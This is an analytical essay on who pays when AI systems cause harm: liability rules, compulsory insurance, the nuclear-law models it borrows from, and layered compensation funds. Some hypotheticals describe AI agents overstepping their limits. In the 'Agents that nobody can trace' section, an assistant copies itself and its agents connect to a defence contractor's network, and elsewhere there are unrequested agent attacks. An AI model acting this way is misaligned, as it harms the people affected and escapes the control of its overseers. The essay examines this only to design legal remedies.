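Joint and several liability looks best for ordinary accidents, because the patients are paid in full and the careless deployer and clinic still pay what they can afford. The developer pays 70 per cent of the bill for 30 per cent of the fault, and can fairly object to that. But the patients chose neither company, whereas the developer chose its customers or chose to publish its model to everyone.

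Legislators have not settled on one answer. *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) finds that India's consumer law seems to cover everyone in the chain without explaining how to divide liability among them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases about automated decisions. Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51 per cent. In the Kenyan case nobody reaches 51 per cent, so the patients would again receive $600,000.

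A rule that divides liability by percentage of fault depends on the people who set the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. When the jurors could blame the AI system, 36 per cent of them did. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to set the percentages again. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

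Given that wide range and the lack of any trial or discussion among jurors, the result is better read as a sign of a possible problem than as a precise estimate. It matters most where the law still applies contributory negligence, under which a victim even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that the victim could collect just as much if blame shifted from a rich deployer to a poor user.

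### Trout's proposal for a single payer

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developers of frontier models solely liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Smaller accidents, including the Kenyan one, would stay under other rules.

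Liability would be strict, and most defences based on the victim's conduct would fail. A developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit their own losses.

Trout would also cap the liability. A cap need not encourage recklessness, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. If a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, unlimited liability would pay out at most $20 billion, while a $60 billion cap fully covered by insurance would pay out $60 billion. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

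Trout expects that making only one party liable would reduce litigation and keep premiums down, presumably because insurers would not have to set money aside for the same disaster under every deployer's and supplier's policy. He would make the developer that party because economic studies tend to find that it can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The same studies find that the operator can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's knowledge of the model and the operator's grows.

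Finally, developers would have to carry insurance, partly to guarantee that damages are paid. Trout argues that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would give them a definite cost before any accident. Requiring insurance would also prevent a market in which only the riskiest firms buy it. Trout expects insurers to pool their money for such large risks, and then to model accidents, inspect laboratories, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. The government would cover risks that private insurers can't.

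### The nuclear rule behind it

Trout takes this structure from nuclear power. The Paris Convention of 1960, reproduced in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability and Transport* (2023), makes the operator of a nuclear installation liable and adds that, with narrow exceptions, "no other person shall be liable". If a reactor leaks because a supplier delivered a bad valve, the neighbours claim from the operator and can't sue the supplier. Vasquez Maignan notes in *Nuclear Liability* (2024) that the operator is strictly liable, but victims must still prove the accident caused their harm. The operator can recover from the supplier only if their contract provides for it. It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

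This is convenient for victims. INLEX's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, by an international group of nuclear law experts, explains that they can claim only from the operator and don't need to pursue anyone else. The rule also protects the industry. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says suppliers, investors and lenders won't join nuclear projects without this protection. AI developers haven't had comparable difficulty getting chips, computing power or capital, so this is a weak reason to channel liability in AI.

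The result is similar in the United States, where a supplier can still be legally liable but the operator has to pay what the supplier owes. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls this "economic channelling" and the treaty rule "legal channelling". If an AI regime copied the American rule, a court could find a deployer careless even though the developer paid.

### Objections to a single payer

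The most obvious objection is that careless deployers would escape liability. Suppose a hospital group ignores the developer's warnings and lets an agent control its drug pumps, and 200 patients die. Under Trout's rule, if this counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the families could claim only from the developer. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* raises the same problem about nuclear suppliers, transporters and consultants, who escape liability whatever they contributed to an accident. The hospital's decision mattered a great deal in this case, though Trout could answer that deployers matter less as models become more autonomous. After paying the families, the developer should be able to recover money from a deployer that was seriously careless.

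AI is also more dispersed than nuclear power. One licensed operator runs a reactor in one place, while thousands of businesses may run copies of the same model. Nuclear law holds the operator liable and protects the reactor's designer. Trout would hold the AI developer liable, but a developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the designer than the operator. The comparison with an operator works better when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can then monitor the model and switch it off.

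Channelling liability to a single company could also pick the wrong one. If the law treated a firm that fine-tuned a model as its developer, a small Nairobi company that adapted an American model to Swahili could become solely liable for a disaster, and the victims could not sue the American company. Tran's warning about start-ups that owe more than they can pay applies especially in poorer countries, where insurance may be harder to find. Channelling should therefore apply only to the company that trained the frontier model, and only while it can prove that it has the required cover. If the cover lapsed, victims should be able to sue everyone again.

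### Moving the cost by contract

Whoever is legally liable, companies will try to make someone else pay. They use disclaimers, which deny responsibility for certain losses, and indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's liability. Even nuclear suppliers, whom channelling already protects, negotiate waivers. An article published by Mondaq describes negotiations in which the supplier and the operator each bring a "mandatory" template, and the employees discussing the wording often don't know the law behind it.

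Under an argument associated with the economist Ronald Coase, it might not matter which company the law makes liable. Suppose the Malaysian firm could prevent $100,000 of expected harm by adding a dose check for $20,000 a year, while the developer would need $200,000 of retraining to do the same. The firm would add the check if it were liable, and if the developer were liable instead, it would gain by paying the firm $20,000 to add it. Patients would get the same protection either way, and only the companies' profits would differ.

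The argument assumes that bargaining is free and that everyone affected takes part. A developer with 10,000 deployers can't negotiate a suitable safety measure with each of them, and it doesn't know many of the people who download its weights. The patients can't bargain at all, because nobody knows who they will be until they are injured. If neither company were liable, the patients would have to pay for the dose check themselves, before they had heard of the chatbot.

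John Wentworth accepts these limits in *Principles For Product Liability* and concludes that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He thinks that is normally the manufacturer, since some of a product's many users will always be careless, whatever the penalty. One reader objected that deliberate misuse is different, because a criminal only has to refrain, while a designer has to outwit an opponent who keeps adapting. Another comment suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victims and then sue the criminal. Victims would then be compensated even if the criminal had no money, but developers would have to insure the public against crime, which goes further than the duty of reasonable care that seems fair for misuse by customers.

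Nguyen and colleagues would mostly let developers and deployers divide liability by contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Their example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. The Malaysian firm has much less bargaining power, and probably has to accept the developer's standard terms or find another model. An indemnity from the firm would be worth at most $100,000 to the developer, and paying that much would bankrupt the firm.

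The law should therefore override any agreement between companies that reduces what victims can claim, and any standard terms that make a small customer pay for defects in the developer's own model. Apart from these limits, large companies could divide the final cost among themselves as they like.

### Altered and stolen models

When a stranger alters an open-weight model, the original developer may have no contract with them and no way to stop them. The EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, much as the product directive treats such a company as a manufacturer. This works if the modifier is a known business, but if someone anonymously removes the safeguards and posts the modified model online, the victims can find only the original developer.

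A fair division of liability between a model's developer and someone who later modifies it would depend on where the dangerous ability came from. The developer should remain liable for releasing the model if it could already write attack code and its safeguards merely hid this, but not if the other person trained the ability into a harmless model. Experts could often tell the difference by testing the original model with its safeguards removed.

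Nuclear law suggests treating the theft of a model like its release, so that the laboratory is liable however good its security was. INLEX lists armed conflict and civil war among the few events that excuse a nuclear operator from liability, and says that terrorism does not. The Paris Convention also tends to hold the last operator responsible for material that has left its site. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a milder rule, under which nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. The strict rule suits frontier model weights better, because outsiders would find it very hard to prove that a laboratory's security was inadequate.

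### Agents that nobody can trace

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT service and sends out some small open-source Qwen agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved connecting to that network.

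If several companies' agents cause one loss and courts can't separate the causes, courts can apply joint and several liability, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. The contractor could then sue any one of the companies for the whole loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that this helps only once the law has settled who is responsible for a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) finds a precedent in corporate law, which assigns liability to a firm as a whole instead of to individual employees. But a temporary swarm of agents, unlike a firm, has no registered owner or bank account.

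Harm caused by AI agents may get harder to trace to particular people. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where agents deal mainly with each other. An agent there may act on strategies it picked up from thousands of others, so that no single person's choices explain the harm. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, and so has a reason to keep the agents hard to trace.

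They distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting entity with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise it directly. They consider thick identity necessary because even careful owners can't predict or watch everything an agent does.

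Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, which would let investigators identify its owners. An A-corp that paid damages would have less money and computing power for its own goals, so they expect its AI managers to supervise their subordinates and avoid causing harm.

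The certificates are more convincing than the incentives, which depend on AI managers responding to financial loss much as a company's directors do. Nobody has shown that they would. Owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so a victim might win a case against an A-corp with $500 in its account and be unable to collect the rest from its owner. Compulsory insurance for every A-corp would reduce that problem, but an agent running on hijacked computers would not register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and would enforce the rules by controlling access to American markets and computing power. If an agent still can't be traced, only a fund could pay its victims.

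### State and military systems

A government that runs an AI system may claim state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally don't judge another country's official acts. Courts often make an exception for commercial activity. According to INLEX, German courts decided after the Chernobyl disaster that the Soviet Union was not immune, because a private company could also have supplied electricity. By that reasoning, a foreign health ministry's chatbot might count as commercial, but an army's hacking agent would not.

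The Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions remove the doubt for civil reactors, because their members waive their immunity from being sued. Members keep their protection against seizure of their property, so a victim could win a judgment and still struggle to collect. Neither convention covers damage from military operations. A separate 1962 convention on nuclear ships never came into force, largely because governments disagreed about including warships. An AI treaty could copy the waiver for hospitals, tax offices and other civilian services, but governments would probably insist on excluding their armed forces.

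## Would compulsory insurance guarantee payment and improve safety?

Compulsory insurance could guarantee payment for most ordinary accidents, because the sums are small enough for insurers to cover. No company can currently buy enough cover for a catastrophe. Insurance could also make developers more careful, but only if insurers check what developers are doing and base premiums on what they find.

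### Companies with too little to lose

Suppose an AI company owns $10 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $200 billion of harm. It could halve that risk by spending $300 million a year. The precaution would save society $1 billion a year on average, more than three times its cost. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it owns, so halving the risk would save it only $50 million a year on average, which gives it no financial reason to spend $300 million.

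A company that can't pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, so the prospect of damages only partly deters it. Steven Shavell, who analysed the problem in 1986, pointed out that such a company also has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the insurer's money would go to victims the company couldn't have paid itself.

If the law made the company hold $100 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The precaution would then save the company $550 million, including the $50 million from before, and cost $300 million, so the company would take it. If the accident happened anyway, the victims would share about $110 billion instead of $10 billion.

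The example assumes that the company is legally liable for the harm and that the insurer can see the precaution, judge its effect and cut the premium to match. If the insurer charged $1 billion whatever the company did, the precaution would again save only $50 million.

The least realistic assumption is that someone would sell $100 billion of cover at cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, even by combining policies. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit. At 6 per cent, $100 billion of cover would cost $6 billion a year, six times the expected payout.

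With $20 billion of cover sold at cost, the precaution would save the company $150 million a year in premiums, half of what the precaution costs. The company would need at least $50 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself. Lower premiums could therefore give a developer a reason to take cheap precautions against a huge disaster, but probably not the most expensive precautions.

Evidence from other industries suggests that firms do escape liability through bankruptcy and that a mandate can reduce the problem. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas, where oil and gas firms had been able to avoid clean-up costs this way. After the state made them arrange financial cover, small firms' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. A mandate for AI might similarly make the industry safer and drive out some small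 developers.

Whether today's AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay an unexpected $20 billion bill, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or their investors might have pulled out. Both have grown a lot since then, but a $200 billion bill would strain even the richest of these companies.

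### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A much smaller company has already failed while people were suing it. Character.AI, whose chatbot Megan Garcia blamed for her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, its owner has since put its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology, and the company sought a buyer for the rest.

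Lawsuits were probably not the only cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and skilled staff. It also faced private claims, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes suits from several states, including Kentucky and Pennsylvania. The company told the court that it hoped to resolve all of these claims and suits through the bankruptcy.

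An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders. If Character.AI sold everything for $50 million and owed $100 million, its creditors would receive 50 cents in the dollar on average, and the injured might receive less. The families who settled with Character.AI early in 2026 had an advantage because Google, a far richer company, settled too. Someone with a new claim against Character.AI alone would be worse off, unless the company had liability insurance. The first reports of the bankruptcy filing gave no figure for any insurance cover.

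### How insurers change behaviour

Insurance can make accidents more likely. Suppose the company in the first example risked causing $80 billion of harm instead of $200 billion. Its $100 billion policy would cover all of it, so at a fixed premium the company would lose nothing by being careless. Without insurance, it could lose its own $10 billion, which would give it some reason to be careful. Economists call this problem moral hazard. In 2004 Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that car insurance, the original model for this proposal, had increased traffic deaths in the United States.

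Insurers can counter moral hazard because they decide whom to cover and on what terms. Before selling a policy to an AI developer, an insurer could ask how the developer isolates dangerous tests from the internet, and send engineers to check. After this assessment, called underwriting, the insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault, exclude certain risks, or charge less for a safer design. It could also make the developer pay the first $50 million of any loss. After an accident, it could refuse to pay if the developer had broken the policy's terms.

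Insurers also have reasons to prevent accidents directly. Once they have sold a policy, every accident avoided increases their profit, and lower risks let them offer lower prices and win customers. Allen (2026) writes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that American car insurers set up a research institute in 1959 whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Trout notes that car insurers also lobbied to make airbags compulsory. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear power stations, employs nuclear engineers who inspect each station and adjust its premium.

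Some of the evidence is more than anecdotal. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in a 2011 paper that Trout cites. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent when one American state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. Another study in Trout's survey found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30 per cent safer, although these drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average.

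Other successes are harder to attribute to insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers' inspectors with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Factories were also installing better machines in those years, so the figure doesn't show how much the inspectors achieved.

### The case against relying on insurers

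Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, American professors of insurance law, argued in 2022 that insurers regulate their customers much less effectively than enthusiasts claim. As Trout summarises their evidence, insurers have often failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win market share, and settled for box-ticking. Competition is part of the reason. If one insurer pays for expert advice that makes a developer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer the developer a lower premium the following year.

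An insurer can also cut its costs without preventing any harm, because it pays only when its customer is liable. Research on employment insurance found that insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did less to make workplaces fairer. Insurers of hacked companies have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, since a written report might prove negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

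Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. According to Allen's account of the study, insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI website, instead describes cyber insurance as a central incentive to improve security, because applicants must answer long questionnaires and pay lower premiums if they have good safeguards. Those answers are weak evidence of good security if nobody checks them, so Schwarcz and Wolff's view seems better supported for most of the market's history.

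Trout accepts many of these criticisms but thinks cyber insurers have started to improve. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and insurers have agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have also made breaches harder to hide.

In a 2025 study, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Trout first considers whether companies already have good reasons to be careful, because if they do, insurance can add little except moral hazard. A chatbot company has a reason to fix common errors because it loses customers when it annoys them. It has much less reason to guard against a rare disaster that would harm strangers, especially if it is a young company racing its rivals. Trout also expects developers to spend too little on safety research,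 because competitors can copy the results, and too little on protecting the industry's shared reputation.

The study then asks whether insurers would work hard enough to prevent losses. These conditions make that more likely:

- The insurer covers a few large companies, so it can afford to study each one. Policies above about $100 million get far more attention than small ones.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. Those that belong to their policyholders, called mutuals, have an especially good record.
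- Insurers do not compete so fiercely that rivals capture the benefit of each other's safety work.
- Liability is clear and strict, so the insurer gains more from preventing harm than from arguing about fault.
- Claims arrive soon after the harm. Asbestos claims came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what companies had done.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution improved matters slightly at best and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced accidents.

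Judging by their record, insurers may price a new AI danger reasonably well once someone has described it, but miss one that nobody has imagined. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, which proved to be within the right order of magnitude. A government report had put it at once in 20,000 years. But insurers had barely considered an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

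Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't pay for the study. The conclusion does little to promote today's AI insurance market, since Trout rejects the kind of loose mandate that would bring such companies many small customers. The study's weakness is that it combines other people's studies of cars, reactors and storage tanks. Nobody has yet measured whether insurance makes AI developers more careful.

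### The insurance market in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude it from policies, according to Allen, and regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of these requests. Most applicants use standard forms that became available in January 2026 from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In July Verisk confirmed that it was working on separate exclusions for AI agents.

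The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because a claimant alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. However, an insurer that is allowed to exclude AI might still cover it. AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed.

Older policies that don't mention AI may not cover the harm it causes. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Similar disputes could follow an accident with an AI agent. For example, some policies cover what "users" do on a company's computers. If "users" means only employees and contractors, those policies may not cover what an agent does.

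The gap in cover is partial. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business policy and found cover excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations. That count probably overstates the gap, because companies don't need every type of policy to cover every risk. Product and general liability policies can still cover injury and property damage from faulty AI, the losses closest to the Kenyan patients' case.

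Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. The losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. An insurer can't calculate a reliable average from losses that vary so widely. It also knows much less than its customers about how they use AI.

A fault in one model could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the clinics' accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total, and will almost never face more than $250 million. If the clinics all use the same model and one fault would injure patients at every clinic, the average is still $100 million a year, but in one year in a hundred the insurer would owe $10 billion. It would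 have to hold enough money for that year or risk going bankrupt.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of around $400 million at one company, but couldn't afford a developer's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A month earlier, the newspaper had reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its settlement from its own funds, and both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries.

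Specialist insurers have begun to fill part of the gap. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors and invented answers for up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million to companies that meet its safety standard, and outside testers check their compliance every three months. These policies are closer to what Trout recommends than an ordinary business policy is, because the insurer examines the AI first. But the largest would cover only one four-thousandth of the $200 billion harm in the first example.

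Abraham and the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument is plausible for everyday losses, but cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature.

Allen wants the American government to speed up the process with four measures:

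1. A national database of AI incidents would give insurers the figures they lack. Companies could report minor incidents confidentially, and a law would make them report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. Federal and state officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and insurers would have to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. The government would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against published standards.
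4. A federal backstop would stand behind the industry for the largest losses.

The database is the most convincing of the four, and even Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make incident reporting compulsory. The proposal for verifiers is less convincing, because developers could pick the most lenient one, as they could under Ball's plan. Weil compares verifiers with the agencies that rated banks' securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license them and that draft laws forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but verifiers would still depend on developers for their income. Allen's study also received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verifier proposal.

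These measures would make insurance easier to buy without requiring anyone to buy it. A developer that expected to escape its debts through bankruptcy could still go uninsured.

### Designing a mandate

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to buy insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to Allen, Bengio thinks the premiums and the insurers' own checks would push developers to invest in safety.

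Allen objects that AI is far more dispersed than nuclear power. That would likely complicate claims after an accident, but it is a weaker objection to making developers insure, since there are fewer companies training frontier models than commercial reactors in the United States, which has roughly one hundred.

Trout compares two ways to write a mandate.

| Choice | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
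|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small accidents with products | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Who may provide cover | Any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Only outside insurers with a high financial rating |

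Trout prefers the narrow version, because it would make a specialised insurer study a few dangerous companies closely. The narrow version would probably need government pressure to start, since insurers are unlikely to offer more than $500 million voluntarily. Trout hopes developers would form a mutual to insure one another. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

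The narrow mandate would not help the Kenyan patients, who were left $400,000 short under proportionate liability because the Malaysian firm couldn't pay all of its $500,000 share. A $500,000 policy would have covered that share. Technology firms typically pay 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy limit for insurance against professional errors, according to Trout. At those rates, a $500,000 policy would cost $1,500 to $15,000 a year. AI cover might cost more, but a small firm could probably still afford it.

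A worldwide regime should therefore have two insurance mandates. Deployers in fields such as medicine would carry modest cover, mainly to guarantee payment, even if insurers did little to make them safer. Frontier developers would carry at least $2 billion in cover for catastrophes, mainly to bring in an outside insurer with its own money at risk. Both minimums would need regular review because inflation erodes the value of a fixed sum.

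The $2 billion policy would have a limited effect on the company in the first example. If the policy were sold at cost, halving the risk would cut the company's premium by $10 million a year, on top of the $50 million it already saves. The total of $60 million would justify a $55 million precaution, such as separating test computers from the internet, but not the $300 million one. The insurer would have little reason to insist on the more expensive one, because its own expected payout would fall by only $10 million. A regulator would have to require such precautions directly.

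A large company can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Captives are common and can be cheaper than outside cover. But if a developer's managers have underestimated a danger, their captive is unlikely to correct them. Trout would not let a captive satisfy the mandate. A captive could still help guarantee payment if a regulator controlled its reserves, so the mandate could reasonably allow captives for small claims but not for catastrophic cover.

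Exclusions could make the mandate worthless. Standard policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear most from AI. Insurers also refuse to cover harm that a customer causes on purpose. The law should state that an AI agent's unrequested attack doesn't count as its owner's deliberate act. Otherwise, an insurer might refuse to pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

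Whether insurance pays a victim also depends on when they claim. Many modern policies are "claims-made", which means they pay only if the victim claims while the policy is in force. If a developer goes bankrupt in 2027 and stops paying premiums, a patient who discovers an injury in 2028 gets nothing from the insurer. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the victim claims. It protects victims better but costs more, because the insurer may have to pay decades later. A compromise would be to require claims-made policies to cover claims made within several years after they end.

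Finally, victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer, as Italy's new decree allows, instead of waiting for a bankruptcy court to share out the company's assets. The insurer should also have to pay them when the company has broken the policy's terms, for example by hiding a dangerous test result, and could then recover the money from the company. British law already requires this of car insurers in many cases. Victims had no part in the deception, so they should be paid even though this rule weakens one of the insurer's threats against the company, which can't repay anything if it is bankrupt.

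### Why insurance needs liability behind it

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the law required the Kenyan patients to prove that the Malaysian firm was careless, and they couldn't, the firm's insurer would owe them nothing, however large the policy. The premium would also be too low, because it would leave out all the harm for which nobody could sue. *Insuring emerging risks* therefore combines compulsory cover with strict liability for some AI harms.

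A negligence rule can also give a large insurer the wrong incentive. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would want them all to meet the industry standard, but Trout points out that it might oppose research that raised the standard, because any developer that fell behind would then be easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer met the standard, so better safety research saves it money.

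Compulsory insurance depends heavily on victims making claims, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI, so even a $2 billion policy would have paid nothing for the clean-up. An insurer that looked only at past claims would also have had no reason to raise OpenAI's premium.

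## Who pays when losses exceed a company's insurance and assets?

Once a company's insurance and assets run out, any further compensation has to come from other developers or governments, and victims bear the losses that remain. Nuclear law already arranges similar sources in layers, but the American and European funds are much smaller than the compensation Japan has paid since the Fukushima disaster.

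### A $50 billion loss

Suppose an AI agent disables hospitals and payment systems in several countries and causes $50 billion of damage. The developer has $2 billion of insurance and $10 billion in assets. The law also requires an industry pool and a group of states to contribute.

| Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | $2 billion | $48 billion |
| The developer, from its own assets | $10 billion | $38 billion |
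| Other developers, through an industry pool | $15 billion | $23 billion |
| States | $13 billion | $10 billion |

Each layer pays only after the one above it has run out of money, because the developer would have less reason to be careful if the pool or the states paid first. The victims recover $40 billion of their $50 billion in losses, or 80 cents in the dollar, compared with 24 cents without the pool and state money. The law would have to specify who bears the remaining $10 billion. If deaths and injuries made up $8 billion of the losses and those claims were paid in full, everyone else would get about 76 cents in the dollar.

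The same layers would cover a much smaller share of the losses from a bigger disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The $40 billion would cover about a third of the hurricane damage and 0.25% of the pandemic's cost.

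### How the United States pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owners of American nuclear power stations owe the public and spreads the cost of a large accident across the industry. The figures below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and date from July 2025.

1. Private insurance for the site pays the first $500 million.
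2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. If a court decides that this may not be enough, the owners pay up to 5 per cent more, which adds about $750 million.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

The first three steps total a little over $16 billion. The scheme costs owners little in a normal year because the payments in the second step, called retrospective premiums, fall due only after an accident. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025.

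The drawback is that owners have only committed to pay the $15 billion, and they can take years to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the industry would supply at most about $2.3 billion annually and need more than six years to pay the full sum. The act also doesn't specify where Congress would get any further money.

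No American nuclear accident has yet reached the second layer, so the part of the arrangement that matters most in a catastrophe is untested. The first layer has a reasonable record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, roughly half the cover then available, though the last lawsuit ended only in 2003.

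### How Europe pays

Many European countries use two linked treaties, the Paris Convention and the Brussels Supplementary Convention. Their current amounts have applied since 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021).

| Tier | Amount | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|
| First | At least €700 million | The operator, through insurance or other financial security |
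| Second | Up to €500 million | The state where the operator's installation stands |
| Third | €300 million | All member states of the Brussels convention together |

The second tier covers losses between the first tier's limit and €1.2 billion, so a country pays less if it makes its operators insure for more than the minimum. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, states fund 35 per cent of the third tier in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP) and 65 per cent in proportion to their nuclear capacity. A country with 10 per cent of the members' combined GDP and 40 per cent of their nuclear capacity would pay 29.5 per cent of the tier, or €88.5 million. A country with the same GDP and no reactors would pay €10.5 million.

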